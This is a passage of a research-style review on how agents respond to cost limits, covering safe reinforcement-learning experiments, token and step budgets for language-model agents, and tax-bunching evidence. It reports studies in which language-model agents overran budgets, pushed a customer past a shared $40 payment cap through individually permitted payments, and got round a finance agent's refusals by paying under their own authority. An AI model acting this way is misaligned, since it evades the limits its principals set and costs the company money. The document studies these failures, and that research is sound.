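The low cost in the Button task, which averaged 14.1 against a limit of 25, was also unintended. Spoor and colleagues had meant each penalty to bring cost close to the limit, and they attribute the miss to smoothing in their estimate of the frontier. Other fixed penalties let cost exceed the limit. Push agents averaged 28 contacts against a limit of 25, and Ant averaged 506 against a limit of 400. As the theory suggests, a small error in a fixed penalty can move an agent to a very different policy.

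The PID rule exceeded the limit in seven of the 16 combinations, compared with four for the ordinary rule. Its worst result was in the Goal task, where it averaged 27.5 contacts under a limit of 10. It may have adjusted too slowly. With the settings used, an excess of 17 contacts adds only 0.0017 to the accumulated part of the penalty at each update. Over 1,750 updates, one every 20,000 time steps, that adds up to about 3, below the fixed penalty of 4.67 chosen for this limit. Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting and note that others might do better. In OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a comparison published with a library of safe-training algorithms, PID control markedly reduced the largest violations.

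Short training can also leave agents well above the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports that three standard algorithms, trained on the Goal task for one million steps rather than 35 million, had average costs of 47 to 52 under a limit of 25. The researchers also tested each agent without the random variation its actions had during training. Removing that variation can change cost further, so an agent that met its limit in training may need a separate check in the form people will use.

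Even if the average across runs meets the limit, individual runs may exceed it, and a designer who deploys one trained agent depends on the result of a single run.

### Aggressive and conservative algorithms

OmniSafe divides algorithms into "radical" ones, which earn more reward but violate limits more often, and "conservative" ones, which do the reverse. It classes the ordinary Lagrangian method and CPO as radical, and P3O and PCPO as conservative. P3O and PCPO earned somewhat less reward and exceeded the limit in fewer episodes. The comparison covers four tasks with at least five runs each.

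Ray and colleagues had already found a stark example of this trade-off. CPO earned 78% of the score that PPO earned without a limit, but its cost exceeded the limit of 25 by 59% as much as PPO's did. Errors in CPO's approximations kept it from enforcing the limit.

A low cost can also come from failure to find a good policy. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, built a small task in which an agent must get as close as possible to the centre of a circle. A forbidden zone surrounds the centre, with a corridor leading in. With a cost limit of 5, one algorithm drove straight through the zone at a cost of about 9 on the three levels where that was possible. Another algorithm, WCSAC, ended with costs of 0.33 and 0.01 on two of those levels because it settled for a spot outside the zone and never learned to use the corridor. Its low cost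 didn't reflect a preference for safety, and a better learner might well have incurred a higher one.

Final cost also doesn't show how safely an algorithm behaved earlier in training. Eckel and colleagues measured the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps during training, as a share of the episode. On one level, an algorithm that ended below the cost limit had longer unsafe runs throughout training than two algorithms that ended above it. Two routes with similar total costs can also differ in how long their unsafe runs last. In their examples, one route spends eight unsafe steps in a row inside the unsafe zone, and another touches its edge for at most three at a time.

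Agents that learn only from recorded data also differ widely in how much of the budget they use. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, compared several such methods on 21 Safety Gym tasks, each under three cost limits. Average cost ranged from 57% of the limit for their own method to 318% for the worst. CDT came closest to the limit, at 106%, and earned the highest average reward. Their own method earned about 30% less than CDT.

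### Agents that track their remaining budget

An agent trained with an ordinary Lagrangian method doesn't observe how much cost it has already incurred in an episode, but researchers can add this to its observations. *Saute RL* starts a counter at the limit d and subtracts each cost as it occurs, so the agent can learn to act differently when little is left. One trained agent can then work under many limits, because the limit is the counter's starting value. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts that starting value automatically during training.

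With such a counter, some agents behave as the theory predicts for a robot with fine control over its cost. In the velocity tasks of *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, agents ran above the speed threshold early in the episode, used up the budget, and then slowed down. Under a budget of 25, average cost was between 21.7 and 25.6 in five of six tasks and 4.5 in the sixth, Humanoid.

The early sprint often did not raise the score. The Ant agent scored 3,089 at a cost of 24.8 with a budget of 25, but 3,290 at a cost of 0.9 with the best of four budgets. Hopper and Walker2d also did better at lower cost. The paper suggests that switching from fast to safe running makes the body unstable. This is stronger evidence of waste than the flat scores in Spoor and colleagues' experiment, because here the same trained agent did better with almost no cost.

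In the navigation tasks, the same method usually left much of the budget unused. It penalizes only the part of an episode's cost that exceeds the budget. A robot among randomly placed hazards can't predict its cost exactly, so it does better to leave some room, like the factory that faces a fine for excess pollution. In one driving task with a budget of 25, the method averaged 11.0 contacts, went over budget in 9.4% of episodes, and scored 33.3. A version that limited average cost had 24.4 contacts, went over in 36.4% of episodes, and scored 34.0, about 2% higher. Another version with an average limit, trained for this budget alone, scored 36.8 with 21.1 contacts, so leaving room did reduce the reward.

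Tracking the budget doesn't work on every task. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested four versions of a Sauté-style counter on the Goal task. As the penalties increased, scores fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes still went far over the budget.

Chance also makes it hard to keep an exact count. Suppose an agent has 10 units left and its best action is equally likely to lead to a place where it will incur no further cost or to one where it will incur at least 20. The expected cost is 10, so the action fits the budget. But if the agent is unlucky, it can't stay within its remaining 10 units. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore reset the budget after each step to the least expected cost from the new position, plus whatever slack the agent had. In this example the budget becomes 20 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. The average is still 10, and a lucky agent can't use up the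 10 units it no longer needs.

Another approach is to spread the remaining budget evenly over the remaining steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) blocks any action that would use more than one step's share, and makes the threshold stricter still in dense or changing traffic. On four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.7%, compared with 8.2% for a driver with no safety mechanism. This comparison doesn't show whether spreading the budget works better than other ways of enforcing it.

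The method suits costs that come in small amounts, such as a measure of closeness to other cars, but it would work oddly for the robot allowed 25 contacts in 1,000 steps. The threshold starts at 0.025 per step, so the program blocks every contact. Once fewer than 25 steps remain, the threshold rises above 1, and the robot may make a contact at every remaining step.

Some agents can also adapt when the limit changes while they are working. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised the limit from 1 to 3 and then to 10 within a single episode. The agent's cost stayed below the current limit, and its reward rose with the limit. When the agent no longer received the limit as input, it exceeded the limit.

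### What simulation can establish

Researchers who use a simulator can change a limit, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the training as often as their resources allow, which gives them strong evidence about cause. In the Goal task, Spoor and colleagues' agents went from 9 contacts to 25 when only the limit changed.

The same approach can show which of several limits are binding. In a driving task from *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, separate limits applied to entering danger zones, touching vases, and knocking vases about at speed. Raising only the danger-zone limit from 0 to 25 increased the danger-zone cost from 2.7 to 5.9, and raising only the limit on knocking vases about increased that cost from 1.7 to 5.2. Raising the limit on touching vases had little effect because the car rarely touched them.

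These experiments can't detect harm that the simulator doesn't count. Each task was tested at only two limits, so they provide little evidence about the range between those limits. The results are also specific to the algorithms and settings tested, as the gap between the ordinary and PID rules shows.

The results are hard to apply elsewhere mainly because an agent under an ordinary Lagrangian method never observes its limit, d. It responds to a penalty, which a program adjusts to steer the agent's cost towards d. The experiments therefore show what the agent and the program do together. They can't show how an agent would behave if it read the limit in its instructions and no program adjusted a penalty as it worked.

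## Experiments with language-model agents given a limit

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing text, including code and requests to other software. Unlike the simulated robots, it can read its limit in its instructions. Studies from 2026 include examples of agents using their whole allowance, ignoring the limit and stopping well short of it.

Most of these studies limit tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps or money, rather than harm. Using tokens hurts nobody, so an agent has little reason to save any that could help with its task. A model trained to avoid harm may hold back more when the limit is on harm. But software can count tokens exactly and show the agent how many remain, which is rarely possible with harm. Agents that can't keep to a token budget are therefore unlikely to do better with a limit on something they can't measure. The experiments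 on penalties apply more directly to harm, since a designer can attach the same penalty to any quantity.

### Agents without budget training

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) tested the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5 in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Most of their tests used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which an agent carries out a person's everyday requests by writing Python code. The agent's instructions included a budget of steps, tokens or API calls (requests that the code sends to an app), and after each step the agent received a message with the amount left. The researchers let agents continue past the limit to see whether they would stop by themselves.

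Without further training, the larger model kept to its token budget in fewer than half its attempts, across budgets from 896 to 3,904 tokens. It solved 37% of the tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller model solved 19%. Those success rates partly reflect weak ability, because 36 steps is generous, given that the larger model used 29 or fewer in about 90% of its attempts after ordinary training.

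The ordinary training rewarded agents for completing the task, regardless of how much they spent. They succeeded more often after it but still often went over budget. They received the same budget messages as before training, but spent about as much under a tight budget as under a loose one.

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave ten other models, including several of the strongest available, a limit that software enforced. Each agent had 5 million tokens and 10 hours to process between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, for example by judging whether a product matched a shopper's search. This budget was far too small for the model to read every item itself, so it had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. The agent could check its remaining tokens at any time and was warned in its instructions that the run would end at the limit.

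Of the 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and in eight of these the agent hadn't delivered the required file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that it would monitor the budget. It then started a script that called the model repeatedly to label thousands of items, and the tokens soon ran out.

In the other 39 runs, the agent declared the task complete before reaching the limit. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 5 on the same task used 4.68 million and 1.00 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left because it had mistaken the first 49 items for the whole set. Its low use of the budget resulted from a mistake, like that of the reinforcement-learning agent that never learned to use the corridor, and is not evidence of restraint.

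The researchers also repeated the 21 runs that had hit the limit, without the cutoff. Claude Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for matching products to searches rose by only 0.07. The limit had therefore lowered some agents' scores a lot and others' only slightly, although part of each change may be chance, since the team repeated each run only once.

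### Poor forecasts of the remaining cost

To finish within a budget, an agent has to estimate how much the rest of the task will take. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this skill in five models on four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They first recorded each model working without a limit. They then replayed the record and, at every stage, asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or report that it could no longer finish within the budget.

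In all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts were too low more often than too high. The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, where its forecast ranges contained the true amount 50% of the time. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting. On attempts that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the attempt.

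An agent with such forecasts can exceed its budget without deciding to. Suppose it has 1,000 tokens left and expects to need 800, but really needs 1,200. It sees no reason to stop until it is too late. The factory that faced a fine could leave the right amount of room because it knew how far its emissions might stray from the plan, but an agent that is too confident in a low forecast will leave too little.

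Even with these forecasts, ending each attempt as soon as the model predicted failure would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed attempts, depending on the model. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because models sometimes predicted failure on tasks they could have finished.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its resource use on the puzzles. Its accuracy in judging whether it could finish rose from about 26% to about 90%. Forecasting the amount was harder, and after training, its predicted ranges contained the true amount 47% of the time. When the researchers trained it to give much wider ranges, this share rose above 90%, but the middle of the range was typically off by 170%. These tests measured only forecasting, and an agent that forecasts accurately might still use too much if nothing discouraged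 it.

### The shape of the penalty

Lamb and colleagues then trained agents with ten rewards that depend on the budget. During training, an agent attempts a task eight times under the same budget. The training program then makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely and those in the lower-scoring attempts less likely. The budget varies from task to task among six values, so the agent can't just learn to spend one fixed amount.

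An attempt earns 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it fails, minus any penalty. Let c be the amount spent divided by the budget. Some rewards drop abruptly when an attempt goes over budget. Under Gate, such an attempt scores 0, and under Gate-Neg it scores −1. Other rewards apply a penalty that grows even while spending is under budget. Linear-Cost, for example, subtracts c/2, up to a maximum of 1. Linear-Mag penalizes only spending over budget, subtracting (c − 1)/2, up to a maximum of 0.5. Rate and Dual also penalize going over budget, but during training the program adjusts how heavily that penalty counts.

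The table gives the scores that follow from the formulas, with learned prices at their maximum. The last column measures success within budget. For each budget, the researchers took the gap between a reward's success rate and the best rate any reward achieved, then averaged these gaps over eight sets of experiments.

| Reward | Penalty | Success, half the budget | Success, whole budget | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Average gap to best (points) |
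|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price and slope after limit | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.9 |
| Gate | Cliff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear-Cost | Slope from the start | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Slope after limit | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.8 |
| Sigmoid | Slope from the start | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.3 |
| Exp-Mag | Slope after limit | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 4.3 |
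| Gate-Neg | Cliff | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Rate | Learned price | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 7.5 |
| Trunc | Attempt ends at limit | 1 | 1 | – | – | 7.6 |
| Linear-Mag | Slope after limit | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.0 |

Under eight of the ten rewards, a success scores the same whether it takes half the budget or all of it. As in a CMDP, spending below the limit is not penalized, so the agent has a reason to spend more whenever doing so improves its chances at all. Under Linear-Cost, using the whole budget instead of half lowers the score by 0.25, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. Yet this penalty reduced success only slightly on these tasks. The average gap for Linear-Cost was less than one point larger than for Dual, the best reward on this measure.

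Gate-Neg generally led to the best compliance, and Gate to more success within budget. To see why, suppose an agent is close to the limit. If it continues, it has a 30% chance of finishing within budget and a 70% chance of failing and going over. Stopping scores 0 under both rewards, since it is a failure within budget. Continuing scores 0.3 on average under Gate, but 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under Gate-Neg. An agent trained with Gate should therefore continue, and it will go over budget in 70% of such cases. An agent trained with Gate-Neg should continue only if its chance of finishing within budget is above one half.

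Linear-Mag did worst, probably because its penalty is too small. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, so completing the task over budget always scores higher than failing within it.

When agents trained with Gate and Gate-Neg exceeded the budget, they usually did so by only a little. This is surprising because both rewards are the same for a small overrun as for a huge one. According to the theory of notches and of limits on risk, that leaves an agent no reason to keep an overrun small. A sudden drop in reward at the limit may therefore lead to smaller overruns than the theory suggests, at least when the agent uses up the budget gradually and can stop at any step.

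Trunc ends every training attempt at the limit, so none exceeds it. But the agent never learns from what happens beyond the limit, and its compliance in training is no evidence that it would stop without a cutoff. Gate lets an attempt continue past the limit but gives it no reward, which led to more success within budget.

### A learned price and a budget of violations

The training program adjusts the learned penalty by the same rule as in the robots' training, but replaces average cost with the share of attempts that go over budget, and the cost limit with the share that the designer allows, δ. This makes the limit a chance constraint. If δ is 5% and the penalty settles above zero and below its maximum, exactly 5% of attempts go over budget, so training uses the whole allowance of violations.

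Each budget has its own penalty for overruns because a single shared penalty would let agents make up for frequent overruns on tight budgets by complying on loose ones. Lamb and colleagues also cap the penalty so that completing a task over budget never scores below failing it within budget. As a result, the share of attempts over budget can stay above δ even at the maximum penalty.

A learned penalty on its own, as in Rate, gave poor results. Training compares the eight attempts at a task with one another. If all eight go over budget, they all receive the same penalty, so the comparison gives the agent no reason to spend less. This outcome is likely early in training, when budgets are tight. Dual adds a penalty that grows with the overrun, so smaller overruns are still penalized less than larger ones.

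The ranking of the best rewards is uncertain because most comparisons use one training run per reward. The 11-point gap between Dual and Linear-Mag is more convincing than the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate.

### What agents do with a larger allowance

After training with these rewards, agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The number of API calls rose steeply with task difficulty but changed little with the budget. The test applied to the robots was to change the limit and see whether usage changed with it. By that test, the limits on steps and tokens were binding, and the limit on calls was much less so. One likely reason is that a task needs certain calls and gains little from others, while an agent can nearly always find a use for more thinking.

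Spending that rises with the budget doesn't prove that agents used all of it. Most of these rewards don't push spending up towards the limit, whereas the robots' training program kept lowering the penalty until their spending reached the limit. The additional spending also seems to have been useful, since agents that spent more generally completed more tasks, counting those they finished over budget. By contrast, a budget 16 times as large hardly changed the score in the robots' velocity tasks.

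Agents also fit more API calls into each step when the number of steps was limited. A step can contain several calls, and the instructions recommended combining them. Even so, agents trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The designers wanted this, but if each call carried some risk, a limit on steps would have left that risk largely uncontrolled, because agents responded to a tighter limit by making more calls in each step.

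The training carried over to budgets the agents had never seen, to harder tasks with unfamiliar apps, and, without retraining, to a different benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios. No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

### A shared cap that no software enforced

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a spending limit shared among several agents. In their simulation, one customer contacts a company five times in a quarter and reaches a different agent each time. Each agent can pay the customer once, up to $20 without approval. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but five $20 payments would come to $100.

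The payment software did not check payments against the cap. Agents could find the cap only by searching an employee handbook, which also prohibited splitting payments to get around it. Another model played the customer, who asked for compensation and did not mention earlier payments.

Agents also had reasons to pay and to skip checking earlier payments. Paying at least a minimum amount, which ranged from 10 to 15 dollars depending on the complaint, added two points to the customer-satisfaction score, and paying nothing subtracted one. Looking up earlier payments took six simulated minutes, and agents were supposed to resolve each complaint within six to ten.

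The team ran 60 episodes with ten models. Total spending exceeded 40 dollars in 48 episodes, and in 47 of these every payment was within the 20-dollar limit. Every model committed such a violation in at least two of its six episodes, and five did so in all six.

Stronger performance pressure made agents more likely to break the cap through individually permitted payments. Half of the episodes had mild pressure, and the other half added stronger instructions about performance, a dashboard that displayed consequences, and warnings from a manager. Total payments exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The average total rose from $62.83 to $71.96, and agents checked the payment history less often. With so few episodes, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% interval for the increase in violations runs from 3 to 30 percentage points.

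Dividing the average total by the average number of agents who paid gives about 17 dollars per payment under mild pressure and 18 under strong pressure. Some agents must therefore have paid more than the 10 to 15 dollars that raised the satisfaction score, bringing them closer to the 20-dollar limit on payments without approval. These averages don't show whether payments bunched at 20 dollars, since an average of 18 could come from many payments of exactly 20 and a few small ones, or from payments spread evenly between 16 and 20.

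Most of the agents that broke the cap probably didn't know that 40 dollars was the limit. In about two thirds of the 48 episodes, the agent whose payment broke the cap could already see how much the customer had received. But it had searched the policy in only six, and only one agent mentioned the cap. In one episode, the billing agent saw that the customer had already received 40 dollars and paid another 10, and then the service-recovery agent saw 50 and paid another 15. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where to put a limit than about how agents treat a limit they have read.

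The researchers then changed the payment software to check the customer's total before every payment. In 20 new episodes with GPT-5.6 Sol, no total exceeded the 40-dollar cap, which the model had exceeded in two of its six earlier episodes. Some agents still got around the finance agent's refusals. When the finance agent refused a payment, another agent made it under its own 20-dollar authority, though the total stayed within the cap.

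### Overruns in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, people have reported agents that ran up large bills. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 such incidents from 2023 to 2026, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects used to build agents. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another 47 entries document related problems, mostly missing budget controls and requests for them.

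Retry loops, in which software keeps repeating a failed request, account for 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involve costs that users couldn't see properly, and 12 involve software with no spending limit at all. These counts are rough, because the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Still, they suggest that many overruns have little to do with how an agent weighs its limit, because the agent often had no working limit.

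The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having budget settings or complaints about cost, and searched them for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop". People also have no reason to file a report when an agent stays within its budget. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular projects without selecting them for cost complaints, and found possible incidents in 12. This figure counts projects, so it doesn't measure how often agents overrun or how many tasks are affected. Only one person classified the reports.

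Eleven of the 110 entries involve an agent that divides its work among several others, which draw on the same budget. Together they can exceed the limit even if each agent obeys it. Suppose 10 dollars remain and two agents each want to spend 8. If both check the balance before either payment is recorded, both go ahead, and the total is 16. Khan reproduced this kind of failure in ordinary Python code, which went over the limit in all 30 runs. A version that let only one agent at a time check and update the balance never went over.

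## Tax records: how many taxpayers stop at a threshold

A taxpayer near a threshold is much like an agent that reads its limit in its instructions. The government publishes the rule, no training steers taxpayers towards the threshold, and those who stop in the right place keep the gain. Tax authorities record where everyone ends up relative to the threshold, so researchers can count how many people take that gain.

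### From a count of incomes to an elasticity

Economists estimate bunching at a kink in four steps.

1. They sort taxpayers into narrow income bands and count the people in each.
2. They set aside the bands around the threshold and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve represents the distribution that would exist without the threshold.
3. In the bands they set aside, they add up the differences between the actual counts and the curve. The total is the excess, B.
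4. They convert B into an elasticity.

The usual way of fitting the curve comes from Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *Adjustment Costs, Firm Responses, and Micro vs. Macro Labor Supply Elasticities*. The conversion comes from Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*. Suppose the tax rate on additional income rises from t₀ to t₁ at an income of k, and the curve has a height of h taxpayers per unit of income there. If the people who stop at the kink would otherwise have been spread above it at the density h, they came from a range of width Δz = B/h. The highest earner among them would have earned k + Δz under the lower rate, which gives

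e = ln(1 + Δz/k) / ln((1 − t₀)/(1 − t₁))

For example, Anagol and colleagues simulate a tax whose rate rises from 10 to 20 percent at an income of 300,000. If the curve has 100 taxpayers per 1,000 of income and the excess is 1,079 people, they must have come from an income range 10,790 wide. The elasticity is then ln(1.036)/ln(1.125), or about 0.30.

Thresholds usually lie at round numbers, which people tend to report even when there is no threshold. Almost 60 percent of self-employed taxpayers in Pakistan report their income in whole thousands, according to Kleven and Waseem. They correct for this by either leaving those people out or subtracting the excess found at equally round numbers that aren't thresholds.

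### Few people stop at most kinks

Saez found clear bunching at only two kinks in the US income tax. One was the income at which the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to people with low earnings, first reaches its maximum. Only self-employed people bunched there. The other was the income at which people start to owe income tax.

South African records look similar. Anagol and colleagues examined five kinks in the personal income tax. Self-employed people bunched strongly at the lowest two and weakly at the third, but not at the top two. Wage earners bunched only at the lowest kink.

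Chetty and colleagues studied why wage earners in Denmark respond so little to tax kinks. Employers set a job's hours, and finding a job with different hours takes effort. A larger kink makes the search more worthwhile, and a kink that affects many workers gives employers a reason to offer jobs with pay right at the kink. Danish tax records fit this account, since larger kinks and kinks that affected more workers produced larger measured elasticities.

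Pakistan allows a comparison of kinks and notches in the same population. A 2008 reform in effect replaced wage earners' notches with kinks at other incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared where the notches had been. They sometimes saw a small excess of taxpayers at the new kinks, but it was not statistically significant.

A lack of bunching at a kink is hard to interpret. Perhaps people would like to stop there and can't, or perhaps their elasticity is so low that they have no reason to. A notch helps separate these explanations, because people who can adjust their income should avoid the dominated range just above it even if their elasticity is low.

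### People in the range that nobody should choose

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) used this range to measure how many taxpayers fail to respond. Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate jumped at each bracket. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed another 12,500 rupees in tax, so the range to avoid was at least 12,500 rupees wide. The records cover every personal tax return filed for 2006 to 2009, about 4 million returns.

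The measure compares the number of people in that range with the number that the fitted curve implies. If the curve implies 1,000 people and 700 are there, 70 percent have not responded and 30 percent have. To estimate how much bunching there would be if everyone responded, Kleven and Waseem divide the observed excess by the share who did respond. An excess of 300 people would become 1,000 (300/0.3).

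The table gives the results from the version of the study in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*. For the self-employed, it covers the four notches from 200,000 to 500,000 rupees and leaves out people who report whole thousands.

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tax on crossing 500,000 rupees | 12,500 rupees | 5,000 rupees |
| Excess below the notch, as a multiple of the curve's height | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
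| Share who stay in the range nobody should choose | 51% to 86% | About 90% |
| Bunching if everyone responded, relative to observed bunching | 2 to 7 times | About 10 times |
| Elasticity, lower estimate | Mostly 0.05 to 0.15 | About 0.05 or less |

Taxpayers bunched sharply at every notch, but most of those who would have landed just above one did not move below it. Among the self-employed, the notches with the least bunching also had the most people who failed to respond. After correcting for these people, bunching was almost the same at all four notches, so differences in willingness to adjust explain little of the variation in bunching.

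Wage earners had less to gain, because their notches were smaller. They were also less able to adjust their income, since employment contracts often fix both pay and hours.

### How frictions hide, spread or create bunching

A fixed obstacle to adjusting income reduces bunching because some people stay where they are. Those who do respond can still place their income precisely, so the peak at the threshold is small but sharp, and more people remain above it than would without the obstacle. This is the pattern in Pakistan. A self-employed person just above one of the upper notches there gave up about 2.5 percent of gross income by staying, so for most of them the obstacle must have been equivalent to losing at least that much.

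Part of the obstacle was confusion. Pakistani tax returns show both a person's income and the tax they calculated from it. Waseem found that the two didn't match for around 15 to 30 percent of people in the ranges nobody should choose, compared with around 5 to 10 percent of people just below a notch. Almost everyone in these ranges had left within three years, but others took their place, and the total share fell slowly as people gained experience of filing.

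Bunching is more spread out when people can't adjust their incomes in small steps. A person may be able to take another shift or contract but not to earn 40 more rand. Anagol and colleagues model this by giving each taxpayer a random set of possible incomes, from which the taxpayer picks the best. If the average gap between possible incomes is 10,000, the probability that a person has no option within x of the threshold is e^(−2x/10,000), where e is the base of natural logarithms. About 82 percent of people then have no option within 1,000 of the threshold, and 37 percent have none within 5,000. The peak is therefore low and wide even if everyone chooses the best income available to them.

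This makes the usual method underestimate the excess, because some of it falls outside the bands that researchers leave out when fitting the curve, and that pulls the curve up. Anagol and colleagues simulated the tax in the earlier example 1,000 times, with a true elasticity of 0.3 and an average gap of 10,000. The usual method gave an average estimate of 0.243, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value in less than a tenth of the simulations. For small businesses in South Africa, the usual method gave elasticities 30 to 50 percent lower than a method that allows for coarse choices.

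Coarse choices could also explain why some people remain above a notch. Someone whose only alternative is a much lower income may do best to stay just over the line. Kleven and Waseem's correction would then overstate how much bunching there would be without frictions. But coarse choices should also spread out the excess of taxpayers below the notch, and Kleven and Waseem describe the Pakistani peaks as very sharp. Inertia therefore seems the better explanation there, though both may play a part.

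People who misread a tax schedule can bunch at a threshold when the real incentives don't justify it. *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) studies the US Social Security Earnings Test, which reduces the pensions of people who claim early and keep working. In 2019, claimants under 66 lost one dollar of benefits for every two dollars they earned above 17,640 dollars. A 63-year-old with a pension of 1,000 dollars a month and earnings of 23,640 dollars would have lost 3,000 dollars that year.

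Most of this loss is temporary. Once this person reaches the normal retirement age, the pension rises by about 16.50 dollars a month, which repays the 3,000 dollars in roughly 15 years. The increase comes in steps. Someone who earns just over the limit loses almost nothing now and gets a full step of the increase later, so a person who understood the rules and wanted to stop near the limit would stop just above it.

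In tax records for 53 million people, Gelber and colleagues found nearly all the bunching just below the limit. They explain this by suggesting that some people think the 50 percent reduction applies to the whole pension. The 63-year-old would then expect to lose 6,000 dollars a year by earning one dollar over the limit, and so would treat a weak kink as a severe notch.

Two further findings support this explanation. Many people who bunched below the limit had earned far more at age 61, some at least $30,000 above it, so they had made more than a small cut. And people whose earnings at 61 were just above the limit were about half a percentage point less likely to be working at 63 or 64 than people just below it. A kink gives someone a few dollars over the limit no reason to quit, but a notch might if they can't reduce their hours slightly. The effect is small, and its interpretation depends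 on the model. Loss aversion, which means disliking losses more than liking equal gains, could also produce bunching below the limit, but in the paper's model it would not produce this drop in employment.

The small businesses in South Africa may have made a similar mistake. At their lowest kink, where tax begins, they behaved as if crossing it cost a lump sum of 340 rand, or about 24 dollars. Anagol and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects confusion about the rate or the real nuisance of making a tax payment.

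### Earning less and reporting less

Taxable income can fall because people earn less or because they report less of what they earn. The difference matters for any limit on a measured quantity, because reporting less harm doesn't prevent harm.

Looking at who reports the income can help separate real changes in earnings from misreporting. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which makes wages hard to misstate, while self-employed people report their own income. Only the self-employed bunched at the US credit, and Saez found that a simple model of tax evasion could account for this. For Pakistani wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared bunching in total taxable income with bunching in employer-reported wages, and concluded that about two thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. Gelber and colleagues used only employer-reported wages, so the bunching they found probably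 reflects real changes in work.

Another way is to find a threshold that changes the reward for cheating but hardly changes the reward for producing. In *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015) found one in Pakistan's company tax. Most companies owed the higher of 35 percent of profit and 0.5 percent of turnover. The two are equal when profit is 1.43 percent of turnover.

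Above that point, a company that invents 100 rupees of costs saves 35 rupees in tax. Below it, invented costs save nothing, because the company pays the turnover tax instead. A company that would otherwise invent enough costs to report almost no profit therefore has a reason to stop at 1.43 percent. Its incentive to produce barely changes, because the turnover tax takes only half a percent of sales.

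Many companies reported profits close to 1.43 percent of turnover. If they had done so only by changing their output, the elasticity of output would have been about 133, according to the tables in Waseem's thesis. A one percent change in what a company keeps from its sales would then change its output by well over 100 percent, which isn't believable. Best and colleagues conclude that most of the response was evasion, and that taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income.

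People can also relabel income without hiding any of it. Pakistan taxed people at the higher self-employed rates if at least half of their income came from self-employment. Waseem reports far more people than expected just below half, and fewer than expected above it. Someone can get below the threshold by describing part of their business income as wages, without changing their work or total income.

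Evasion may also explain why so many taxpayers stop at the threshold where tax begins. In a later study of Pakistani reforms, *Does Cutting the Tax Rate to Zero Induce Behavior Different from Other Tax Cuts?*, Waseem (2020) found that taxable income responded far more to cuts that brought the rate to zero than to other cuts of similar size. The evidence suggested that this was because the cost of evading changes abruptly when a person owes no tax, rather than because a zero rate is easier to notice.

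### The dispute over what bunching can identify

Sören Blomquist and co-authors argue that researchers can't determine an elasticity from bunching at a single kink without making assumptions about what they can't observe. Everyone who stops at a kink reports about the same income, so the records don't show how their incomes would have been spread out under a single tax rate. The fitted curve is only a guess at that spread.

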